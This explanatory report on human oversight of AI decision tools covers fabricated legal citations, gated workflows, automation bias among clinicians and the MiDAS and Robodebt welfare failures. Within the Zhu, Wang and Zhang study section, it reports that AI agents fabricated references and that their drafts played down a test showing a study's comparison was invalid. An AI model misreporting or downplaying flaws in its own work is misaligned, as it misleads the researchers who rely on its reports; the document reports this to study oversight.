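A background check reverses the usual roles, so the person does the work and the model interrupts only when it detects a probable mistake, as AI Consult does for clinicians in Kenya. If the model is wrong, it usually causes an unnecessary interruption, because the person's decision stands unless they change it. But suppose clinicians make 500 mistakes in 10,000 visits, and the model flags 70% of these and 5% of the correct decisions. It will raise 350 true alerts and 475 false ones, so clinicians may start to dismiss them all. They may also assume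 that any decision the model doesn't flag is correct, although it has missed 150 mistakes.

Tiered alerts are meant to limit this fatigue. A dangerous drug interaction might block the prescription until the doctor responds, while a missing blood pressure reading might only put a mark in the margin. The doctor then has fewer interruptions and more reason to take each one seriously. At Kenwood, by contrast, fifteen people received the same alert, whether they had to act on it or only know about it. But a serious error placed in the low tier gets little attention, so tiered alerts need a model that separates serious cases from trivial ones.

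Gates are points where work stops until a person approves it. A gate can come before the result is visible, so that the person approves the method without knowing whether they will like the answer. For example, an engineering firm could set the loads and safety margins for a bridge before it runs an AI tool's design through the calculation. This prevents people from excusing a weak method because it gave a convenient result. However, work has to wait for the approver, and a problem that shows up only in the results needs a later gate.

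Mechanical checks can find some errors without human judgement. A mechanical check is ordinary code that applies a fixed rule, for example that a column must add up or a dose must not exceed the maximum. It works as well on the ten-thousandth case as on the first, but it misses any error its rule doesn't cover, so a dose below the maximum can pass even if it is wrong for the patient.

Finally, a deployer can delay an action or make it reversible. If the software at Kenwood had held back the principal's notification until the safety office decided, the principal would never have received it. If there had been a real gun, though, the school would have lost the two minutes the office took to decide. Waiting is less dangerous for a benefits office, which can give a claimant notice before it stops a payment. These measures help only when somebody notices the error, so they don't help a claimant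 who was never told about a benefit and therefore has no decision to contest.

### An example: fabricated legal citations

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies of the cases, the lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, lists ten instances of fabricated case law in *Mata*, one of false quotation and seven of real case law misrepresented.

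The problem has grown quickly. The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By May 2026 it had 1,455. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters in October, 1,264 of them from 2026. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). These counts are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI and caused no trouble.

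Most American entries in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for people representing themselves and 587 for lawyers. Of the 587, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these sums include both penalties and awards of the other side's legal fees.

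#### Would a better tool solve it?

Legal research companies try to reduce the model's errors with retrieval, in which the software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the best-known test, by Varun Magesh and others, in which such tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In an earlier study, general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% or more. These figures are dated, since they describe products from around 2024, but they suggest that retrieval helped a great deal and still left many errors.

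Newer evidence doesn't show steady improvement. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, which has since been followed by newer models, did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Products made for lawyers still appear in sanctions cases. Vaquill reports that in April 2026 a lawyer before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel.

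#### Which check finds which error

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that a company called LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. The shares below come from that analysis.

| Error | Share of errors | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Look up the citation in a database |
| The quotation is not in the opinion | 20% | Search the text of the opinion |
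| A real case is wrongly described | 26% | Read the opinion |

Social Science Space (2025) also found that fabricated citations were the most common type of error. Other common types included misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

A lookup is a mechanical check in which software picks out each citation and searches for it in a database of court decisions, such as the free one run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The software should compare the names of the parties as well as the volume and page, because an invented case can carry the page number of a real one. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, says that checks against court records can catch many of AI's legal mistakes. Databases have gaps, so a missing result does not prove that a case is fake, but the lawyer then knows which citation to investigate.

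The lookup would miss errors in how a real case is described. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable. The case may come from another jurisdiction or be out of date, or the cited passage may be from a dissent. The 53% figure probably also overstates what a lookup can achieve, because a judge or opponent will notice a nonexistent case more easily than a subtle misreading of a real one.

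Deleting the cases that the lookup flags is not enough either. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which led to the $110,204 award, the court called it a cover-up when lawyers removed the fake cases from their filing but left in the statements of law those cases were cited to support.

The *Flycatcher* case, a trademark dispute in New York, shows what can happen when several checks share a weakness. A lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. After he made similar errors in two more filings, the judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Looking up the citations would probably have caught all 14 in minutes. Somebody would still have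 had to read the other 46 cases, which would take nearly eight hours at ten minutes each, and lawyers skip this checking because it takes so long.

A law firm could make citation checks harder to skip by having its software block a filing until each cited case has been looked up and a named person has confirmed reading it. Courts need a similar safeguard for their own documents. A Mississippi federal judge issued a restraining order that cited a non-existent case and invented declarations, after a law clerk had used AI on a draft. The judge's court said the draft should never have been docketed. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, moved the case to a different judge in October 2026, as Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts.

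Law-firm procedures don't cover people who represent themselves. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. It describes sanctions as reactive and unevenly applied. If courts looked up the citations in every filing, the check would cover everyone, and courts would find fake cases before the other side spent money responding to them.

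### Gates in AI-assisted social science

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, measured the effect of changing the workflow while keeping the model the same. They used AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to carry out social-science studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In one arm, the agents did every stage without needing approval. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method and publication. The researcher chose the question before seeing any estimates and approved the method before seeing the final ones.

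Each arm had 100 runs, 25 on each of four datasets. Three of the datasets were large modern collections of health and household data, and the fourth came from population registers of Qing-dynasty China. Three experts graded every run without being told which arm it came from.

| | Agents alone | With gates and fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Critical failure | 72% | 16% |
| Question feasible with the data | 37% | 83% |
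| Credible method for showing cause | 31% | 65% |
| Output consistent with the results | 29% | 78% |

Fabrication, including invented references, was the main fault in 21 runs with the agents alone and in 3 with the gates and fixed code. The overall failure rate fell most for the Qing registers, from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that oversight helps most with material that was rare in the model's training data, though four datasets are too few to establish this.

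The 16% failure rate makes the redesigned workflow look better than it was, because a run counted as a success if the researcher refused to approve a flawed study. In that arm, 35 of the 100 runs lacked a credible method, so at least 19 had this defect without counting as failures, presumably because the researcher stopped them. Stopping a bad study is a benefit, but it matters less to somebody who needs a usable answer. For them, the fairer comparison is the share of runs with a credible method, 65% against 31%. The graders would also have known which arm a record came from if it ended in a refusal.

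The two arms differed in the code as well as the gates, so Zhu and colleagues ran 80 more studies to separate the effects. These are the failure rates, with 20 runs in each cell:

| | Gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

The evidence is stronger for fixed code than for gates. With fixed code, 11 of 40 runs failed, compared with 23 of 40 without it. With gates, 13 of 40 runs failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them, a difference that chance could fairly easily produce. The study supports changing the workflow, but more of the gain may have come from mechanical steps than from human approval.

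It is also unclear how much it helped to require approvals before the results were visible. In one run, the agents proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. A statistical test showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, which ruined the comparison. The agents' early drafts played this down. The researcher refused to approve the study, but only at the publication gate, after the results were in.

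Unlike social scientists, who can abandon a study that fails at a gate, a hospital or benefits office still has to decide each case that fails, which creates work for somebody.

### Time, workarounds and tools that should go

Extra steps take time, and people find ways around them. For example, a lawyer who has to confirm having read 60 cases can tick the box without opening any of them. Reinmund and colleagues describe care workers who had to collect and enter data for a tool, and report that this kind of added work lowers efficiency and encourages workarounds.

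Checking everything can also be a poor use of attention. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two sets of 41 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look at borderline cases, or for the kinds of mistakes the system tended to make. But that requires knowing where the model is weak, so a good workflow depends partly on measurements made while improving the model.

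Some gates are not worth having at all. Zhu and colleagues include a theoretical model in which a researcher divides a fixed amount of effort between a gate at one stage and general oversight. The best share for the gate is

λ = (1/a) ln(χna/g)

where n is the number of candidate outputs the AI produces at that stage, χ is how tightly their quality clusters, and a and g are the productivity of effort at the gate and in general oversight. If χna is no greater than g, the best share is zero. With χ = 2, a = 2 and g = 4, for example, the gate should get about 80% of the effort when there are five candidates and none when there is one. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real office, so the formula can't tell a manager where to put a gate. It does show that even supporters of gates expect some to cost more than they return.

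A harder problem is that good checks can keep a bad tool in use. McCradden and colleagues cite research on Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system that relied heavily on nurses to press care teams to respond to its outputs. A hospital that credits the software with the result could keep paying for it and cut the time nurses have for this work.

In the running example, managers who look only at final decisions see an error rate of 2.95%, although the tool is wrong 5% of the time. If the same staff would make errors in 3% of cases without the tool, using it and reviewing every output prevents five errors in 10,000 cases. The tool is then hardly worth keeping unless reviewing an output is much quicker than doing the task. To find this out, the organisation has to measure the tool's errors before review and the staff's errors without the tool. It should also decide in advance what result would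 make it stop using the tool, because withdrawing the tool becomes much harder once staff have built their routines around the checks.

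## The case for removing the reviewer or the tool

Under both repairs, an organisation keeps the tool and has somebody check it. Some critics would remove the reviewer wherever the model does better alone. Others doubt that any reviewer can make the tool safe, so they would stop using it for at least some decisions.

### When review adds errors

With e, c and w as before, reviewers reduce the number of errors only when

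e > w/(c + w).

In the running example, reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct outputs, so review adds more errors than it removes once the model's error rate falls below about 1.6%. If a better model makes only 100 errors in 10,000 cases, the reviewers correct 60 of them but spoil 99 correct outputs. That leaves 139 errors, compared with 100 without review.

The cost of review raises the model error rate at which reviewing breaks even. At the earlier costs of 1 for a review and 20 for an error, reviewing every output in the running example costs 10,000 and prevents 205 errors, worth 4,100. Review would be worth its cost only if the model were wrong in at least about 10% of cases. But if an error cost as much as 100 reviews, the benefit of reviewing would be about twice its cost, so the argument for removing reviewers is weakest where errors do the most harm.

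Some general evidence suggests that adding a person can make results worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known example comes from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, and the other half had only their usual resources, such as Google and a medical reference site. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

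Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and outscored the unaided physicians by an estimated 16 points, with an interval from 2 to 30. The physicians who used GPT-4 would probably have scored higher if they had handed in its answers unchanged.

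However, the model's score comes from only three runs through six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined. The physicians wrote their own prompts without training. They also weren't reviewers in the usual sense, because nobody gave them the model's answer to check. The trial measured what happens when doctors get access to a chatbot, not how many of its errors they would catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that nobody tested why the physicians failed to match the model.

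Later results show more benefit from assistance. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports that those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. Its own experiment, run in 2023, had 50 physicians answer four questions about a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, consult GPT-4, and then revise their answers. Accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points. No physicians revised their answers without the model's help, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

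Written cases make a model look more capable than it would be in a clinic, because someone has already done part of the work. In the 2024 trial, clinicians had collected and summarised each patient's history, examination and test results. In a clinic, a model would have to get the history from a patient who may forget or omit details. In the video experiment, the physicians had to read a heart tracing themselves, while GPT-4, which accepted only text at the time, received a description of the abnormality. The researchers doubt that this mattered, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without that finding.

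Models can now read images, but they make serious mistakes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test in which five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, read one head scan. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blockage for a bleed, which needs very different treatment, and put it on the wrong side of the brain. One scan isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and developers have since released newer models.

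A model's advice can also change after a hospital has tested it. When Goh, Bunning and colleagues repeated their case in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days, when the correct answer was to send the patient to the emergency department. A hospital without reviewers could easily miss such a change, but many reviewers might have approved the wrong advice, since 62% of the physicians had initially given the same answer.

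### A system that acts alone

IDx-DR, the eye-screening tool described earlier, already works without a clinician reading the images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018, but only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics must use a particular camera. In its announcement, the FDA excluded patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, patients who had had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, and pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can progress very quickly. The tool also screens for only one disease, so a patient with a negative result may still have glaucoma.

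People with a positive result go to an eye specialist, so only negative results take effect without a doctor's check. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have the disease. At the trial's 87% detection rate, the tool would miss 65 of them. Their results would advise them to return in 12 months, when the tool would have another chance to detect the disease. That delay is tolerable for a disease that usually develops slowly, but a second test in 12 months would be useless for a stroke. IDx-DR shows that a tool can work without a reviewer when the task is narrow and most missed cases can wait until the next screening.

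Toma and Yusupov object to automating diagnosis more generally. They estimate that full coverage would require 50,000 to 150,000 specialised classifiers, and that the devices regulators have cleared cover less than 1% of that number. They also argue that population statistics cannot provide certainty about one patient. Neither point is a strong objection to automating a single task, since a clinic that screens for one disease needs only one classifier, and doctors are uncertain about individual patients too. Their concern that doctors would lose skills if software handled routine cases is more serious, and it matches Bainbridge's warning about industrial operators.

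### Green's case against oversight rules

Critics of government algorithms often have the same doubts about reviewers but reach a different conclusion. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff can override the algorithm, and others demand that human review be "meaningful". He argues that research gives little reason to expect any of these to work. People tend to defer to automated advice, explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Agencies also adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to spot the algorithms' mistakes.

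Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad tools easier to adopt. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the employee who has the final say, and can blame that employee when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

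Green argues that courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court has to ask whether it is good enough to do so.

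He would have agencies improve a flawed algorithm or stop using it. Before adopting one, an agency would have to publish a report that justifies it. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however accurate the software became. For the rest, the choice would depend on the algorithm and on how much individual judgement the decision needs:

| | Little judgement needed | Much judgement needed |
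|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Green therefore accepts some automation without a reviewer, and screening for retinopathy would probably qualify. Green would require an agency that wanted to rely on human oversight to test it first, with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. The agency could go ahead only if their decisions improved and the public or an elected body approved. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already votes on surveillance technology.

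Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments and from risk scores in criminal justice, so it may not apply to a radiologist who has years of practice with one tool. He would also require an agency to show that an algorithm works before adopting it, but not to show that its old procedure works. Green points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other reforms. But testing an algorithm takes time, and people continue to suffer from the old procedure's errors in the meantime.

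### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, in late 2013. A state report described it as designed to operate without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). It flagged people for benefit fraud and decided many cases alone, but referred others to an investigator. The agency ended the automatic decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

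| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

This is weaker evidence for keeping the investigators than it appears, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and may have given them the ones with better evidence. The review also covered only findings of fraud. It left out any flags that investigators had dismissed, so 44% is not the share of the computer's errors that they missed. Claimants whose cases were reversed may still have owed money, since the agency said that in most of these cases people had received too much but had not intended to cheat. The much-quoted error rate of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

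The investigators' record is still poor, and an interim review helps to explain why. It covered 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of these reversals to averaging wages over a whole quarter. For example, somebody might earn $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other seven. Averaging credits them with about $462 in every week, so they appear to have hidden wages throughout their claim.

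An investigator who accepted the averaged wages would have repeated the computer's mistake. Better calibration wouldn't have helped either, because the error came from a rule that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency could probably have found the problem before launch by comparing averaged wages with weekly pay records for a few hundred old claims. Green's process would require such a test. But MiDAS is a poor example of his complaint that human oversight gives false reassurance, because most of these cases had no human oversight.

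### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, its Robodebt scheme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with the fortnightly income they had reported while on benefits. Anyone with irregular work could appear to have hidden earnings. If they didn't supply payslips or other proof, the government could demand repayment based on the average. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

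The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. Automation made it easy to apply the method to hundreds of thousands of people without the checks that staff had previously made. If the government had hired reviewers and told them to accept the averages, the debts would still have been unlawful. Green's public report might have exposed the legal problem in time, but officials who ignored legal advice could also have left it out of the report.

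### Contesting a decision

Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when an organisation claims a system is safe because it has a "human in the loop" but gives no evidence of what that person achieves. "Human in the loop" comes from control engineering, where an operator steers a machine, sees what it does and adjusts. A caseworker who approves a benefit decision may never find out what happened to the claimant, and without that feedback there is no loop. A token reviewer can even leave claimants worse off, because some rights in EU data-protection law apply only to solely automated decisions. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it doesn't measure how often organisations use "human in the loop" misleadingly.

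*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) adds that debates about oversight concentrate on the professional who uses the system, and argues that it matters more whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. Some researchers have designed explanations that tell a rejected applicant what to change to get a different result, such as paying off a debt. These explanations don't help someone whom a system has wrongly accused of fraud, because that person needs the agency to correct its record.

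Appeals corrected few of the errors in Michigan. Only about 7% of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period went through an appeal, and the agency later reversed about 70% of the rest. This was partly because of poor notices. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not properly notified people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Under Robodebt, people were invited to correct the figures, but they had to find payslips that could be years old, and those who couldn't were left with the debt.

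A right to contest a decision therefore needs a notice that gives reasons, enough time to reply, and an official who can get the missing records and reverse the decision. It may also need a court. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court let people whom MiDAS had accused seek damages from the state, which had argued that no law allowed them to sue it. The majority did so because, as Justice Megan Cavanagh put it, "a right must be enforceable" (Michigan Public, 2022). The ruling came nearly seven years after the agency stopped the automatic decisions.

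### What people add and what they get wrong

Defenders of human review reply that a reviewer may know something the model doesn't. In Michigan's interim review, 15% of the reversals, or about 1,000 cases, came after the agency reached the claimant and got new information. Administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, and the agency said that hearings often produced facts it had never received. The agency staff and judges in these cases could ask questions. There is much less reason to keep a reviewer who sees only what the model sees and has no time to contact anyone.

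Supporters of keeping a flawed tool can reply that unaided staff make errors too. Only 12% of the physicians in the video experiment chose the right initial response before they saw GPT-4's advice. Michigan's 41% figure comes from a period after staff had taken over all fraud decisions, although it also covers other disputes, and some of the appeals probably concerned older decisions. The possibility of staff error is another reason to measure how staff do without the tool. But an agency has to stop using a tool whose method is unlawful, as Robodebt's was, whatever the comparison shows.

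## Whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

In the running example, reviewers correct 60% of the model's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct outputs. Both figures are assumptions, and few studies measure both rates. Researchers more often compare people alone, AI alone and people working with AI, which shows whether review helps on balance.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher than people alone. But they scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

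When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person, so a tool that outperforms staff tends to lose some of its advantage under that arrangement.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a team that used the same set-up for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. With the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, because the AI was wrong on 27% of the pictures and their accuracy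 with its help was 17 points higher than its own. With the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as most reviewers do. They gained 0.19 in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, though this could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to tell whether this works better.

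The results varied widely between experiments, and the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors, so the average predicts little about any one workplace.

Later syntheses mostly agree. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date by finding new studies and extracting their results. It covers mostly newer studies of generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set, and also finds that people do better with AI than without it, but that the pair does worse than the better of the two working alone. Results were better where the person and the AI divided the work. These estimates depend on how accurately the agents read the papers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so the average loss may come largely from older experiments.

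People may also do better than these experiments suggest, because participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis and found that most of the studies left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether they had been right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better combined human–AI results, though the difference is tentative. Many reviewers in real workplaces don't get this feedback either.

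### When the advice is wrong

Reviewers' average accuracy can look acceptable even if they miss most of the model's errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether reviewers catch such errors. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating from a simulated AI, which was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases.

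| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the catch rate, which is well below the running example's 60% for both groups. At these rates, very experienced radiologists would be right on about 71% of the last 40 cases, barely more than the simulated AI's 70%, and inexperienced ones on about 62%. These figures don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the same images unaided, so they don't prove that the suggestions caused every wrong rating. A wrong rating also isn't always a missed cancer, since the scale has several steps.

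AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists read mammograms with AI prompts. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which helps to explain why they didn't catch the AI's errors.

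Experience gives some protection, though studies differ on how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the AI's errors did affect very experienced radiologists in the mammography study. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found that wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points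 for both.

Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

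Physicians who received unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the errors reduced accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 29 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

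There is less evidence from outside medicine. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct ratings. They found 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. Noticing an error also had little effect on what the experts recorded. They revised 21% of their own ratings after an incorrect AI output and 17% after a correct one.

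### What moves the catch rate

People check less when checking takes more effort. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Some saw a short ChatGPT explanation that included a verdict, and others saw ten Wikipedia passages. Both groups were right about three quarters of the time, but each claim took 2.53 minutes with the passages and 1.01 with the explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, accuracy was 54% with the passages, 35% with the explanation and 49% with no help. At those speeds, checking 10,000 outputs would take about 250 more hours with the passages. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to a system when its output is harder to verify.

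There is much less direct evidence on time pressure and volume. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, but gives no figure for AI errors. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still followed bad advice, so an office that allows one minute has no reason to expect better results.

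Rare errors are also harder to catch. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Errors were common in the studies above. The simulated AI in the mammography study was wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases, and half of the altered set in the Pakistani trial contained planted errors. Reviewers of a tool that is wrong 5% of the time may catch an even smaller share of its errors than the reviewers in those studies did.

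Some errors get through because the reviewer would have made them anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. AI diagnostic software produced diagnoses in every consultation but showed them to the doctors in only some. When its leading diagnosis was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and in 38.8% if they couldn't.

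The 17-point difference could be due to chance in a study this small. But the 38.8% is a reason to be careful when interpreting other experiments, because it would look like automation bias in a study that only counted how often doctors agreed with wrong advice. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has judged the case does not prevent these shared errors.

Fluent explanations make wrong answers more persuasive. Si and colleagues found that people spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones. Many said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar effect for citations. Physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's help. Those who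 had been wrong alone adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who had been right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. These averages conceal a large difference:

| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after being wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice after being right | 92% | 35% |

The physicians themselves judged whether a cited source supported the answer. Some may have said it did because the answer had already persuaded them, so the citations probably didn't cause the whole difference. Still, a real case cited in a legal brief could likewise make a lawyer less likely to notice that the case doesn't support the argument.

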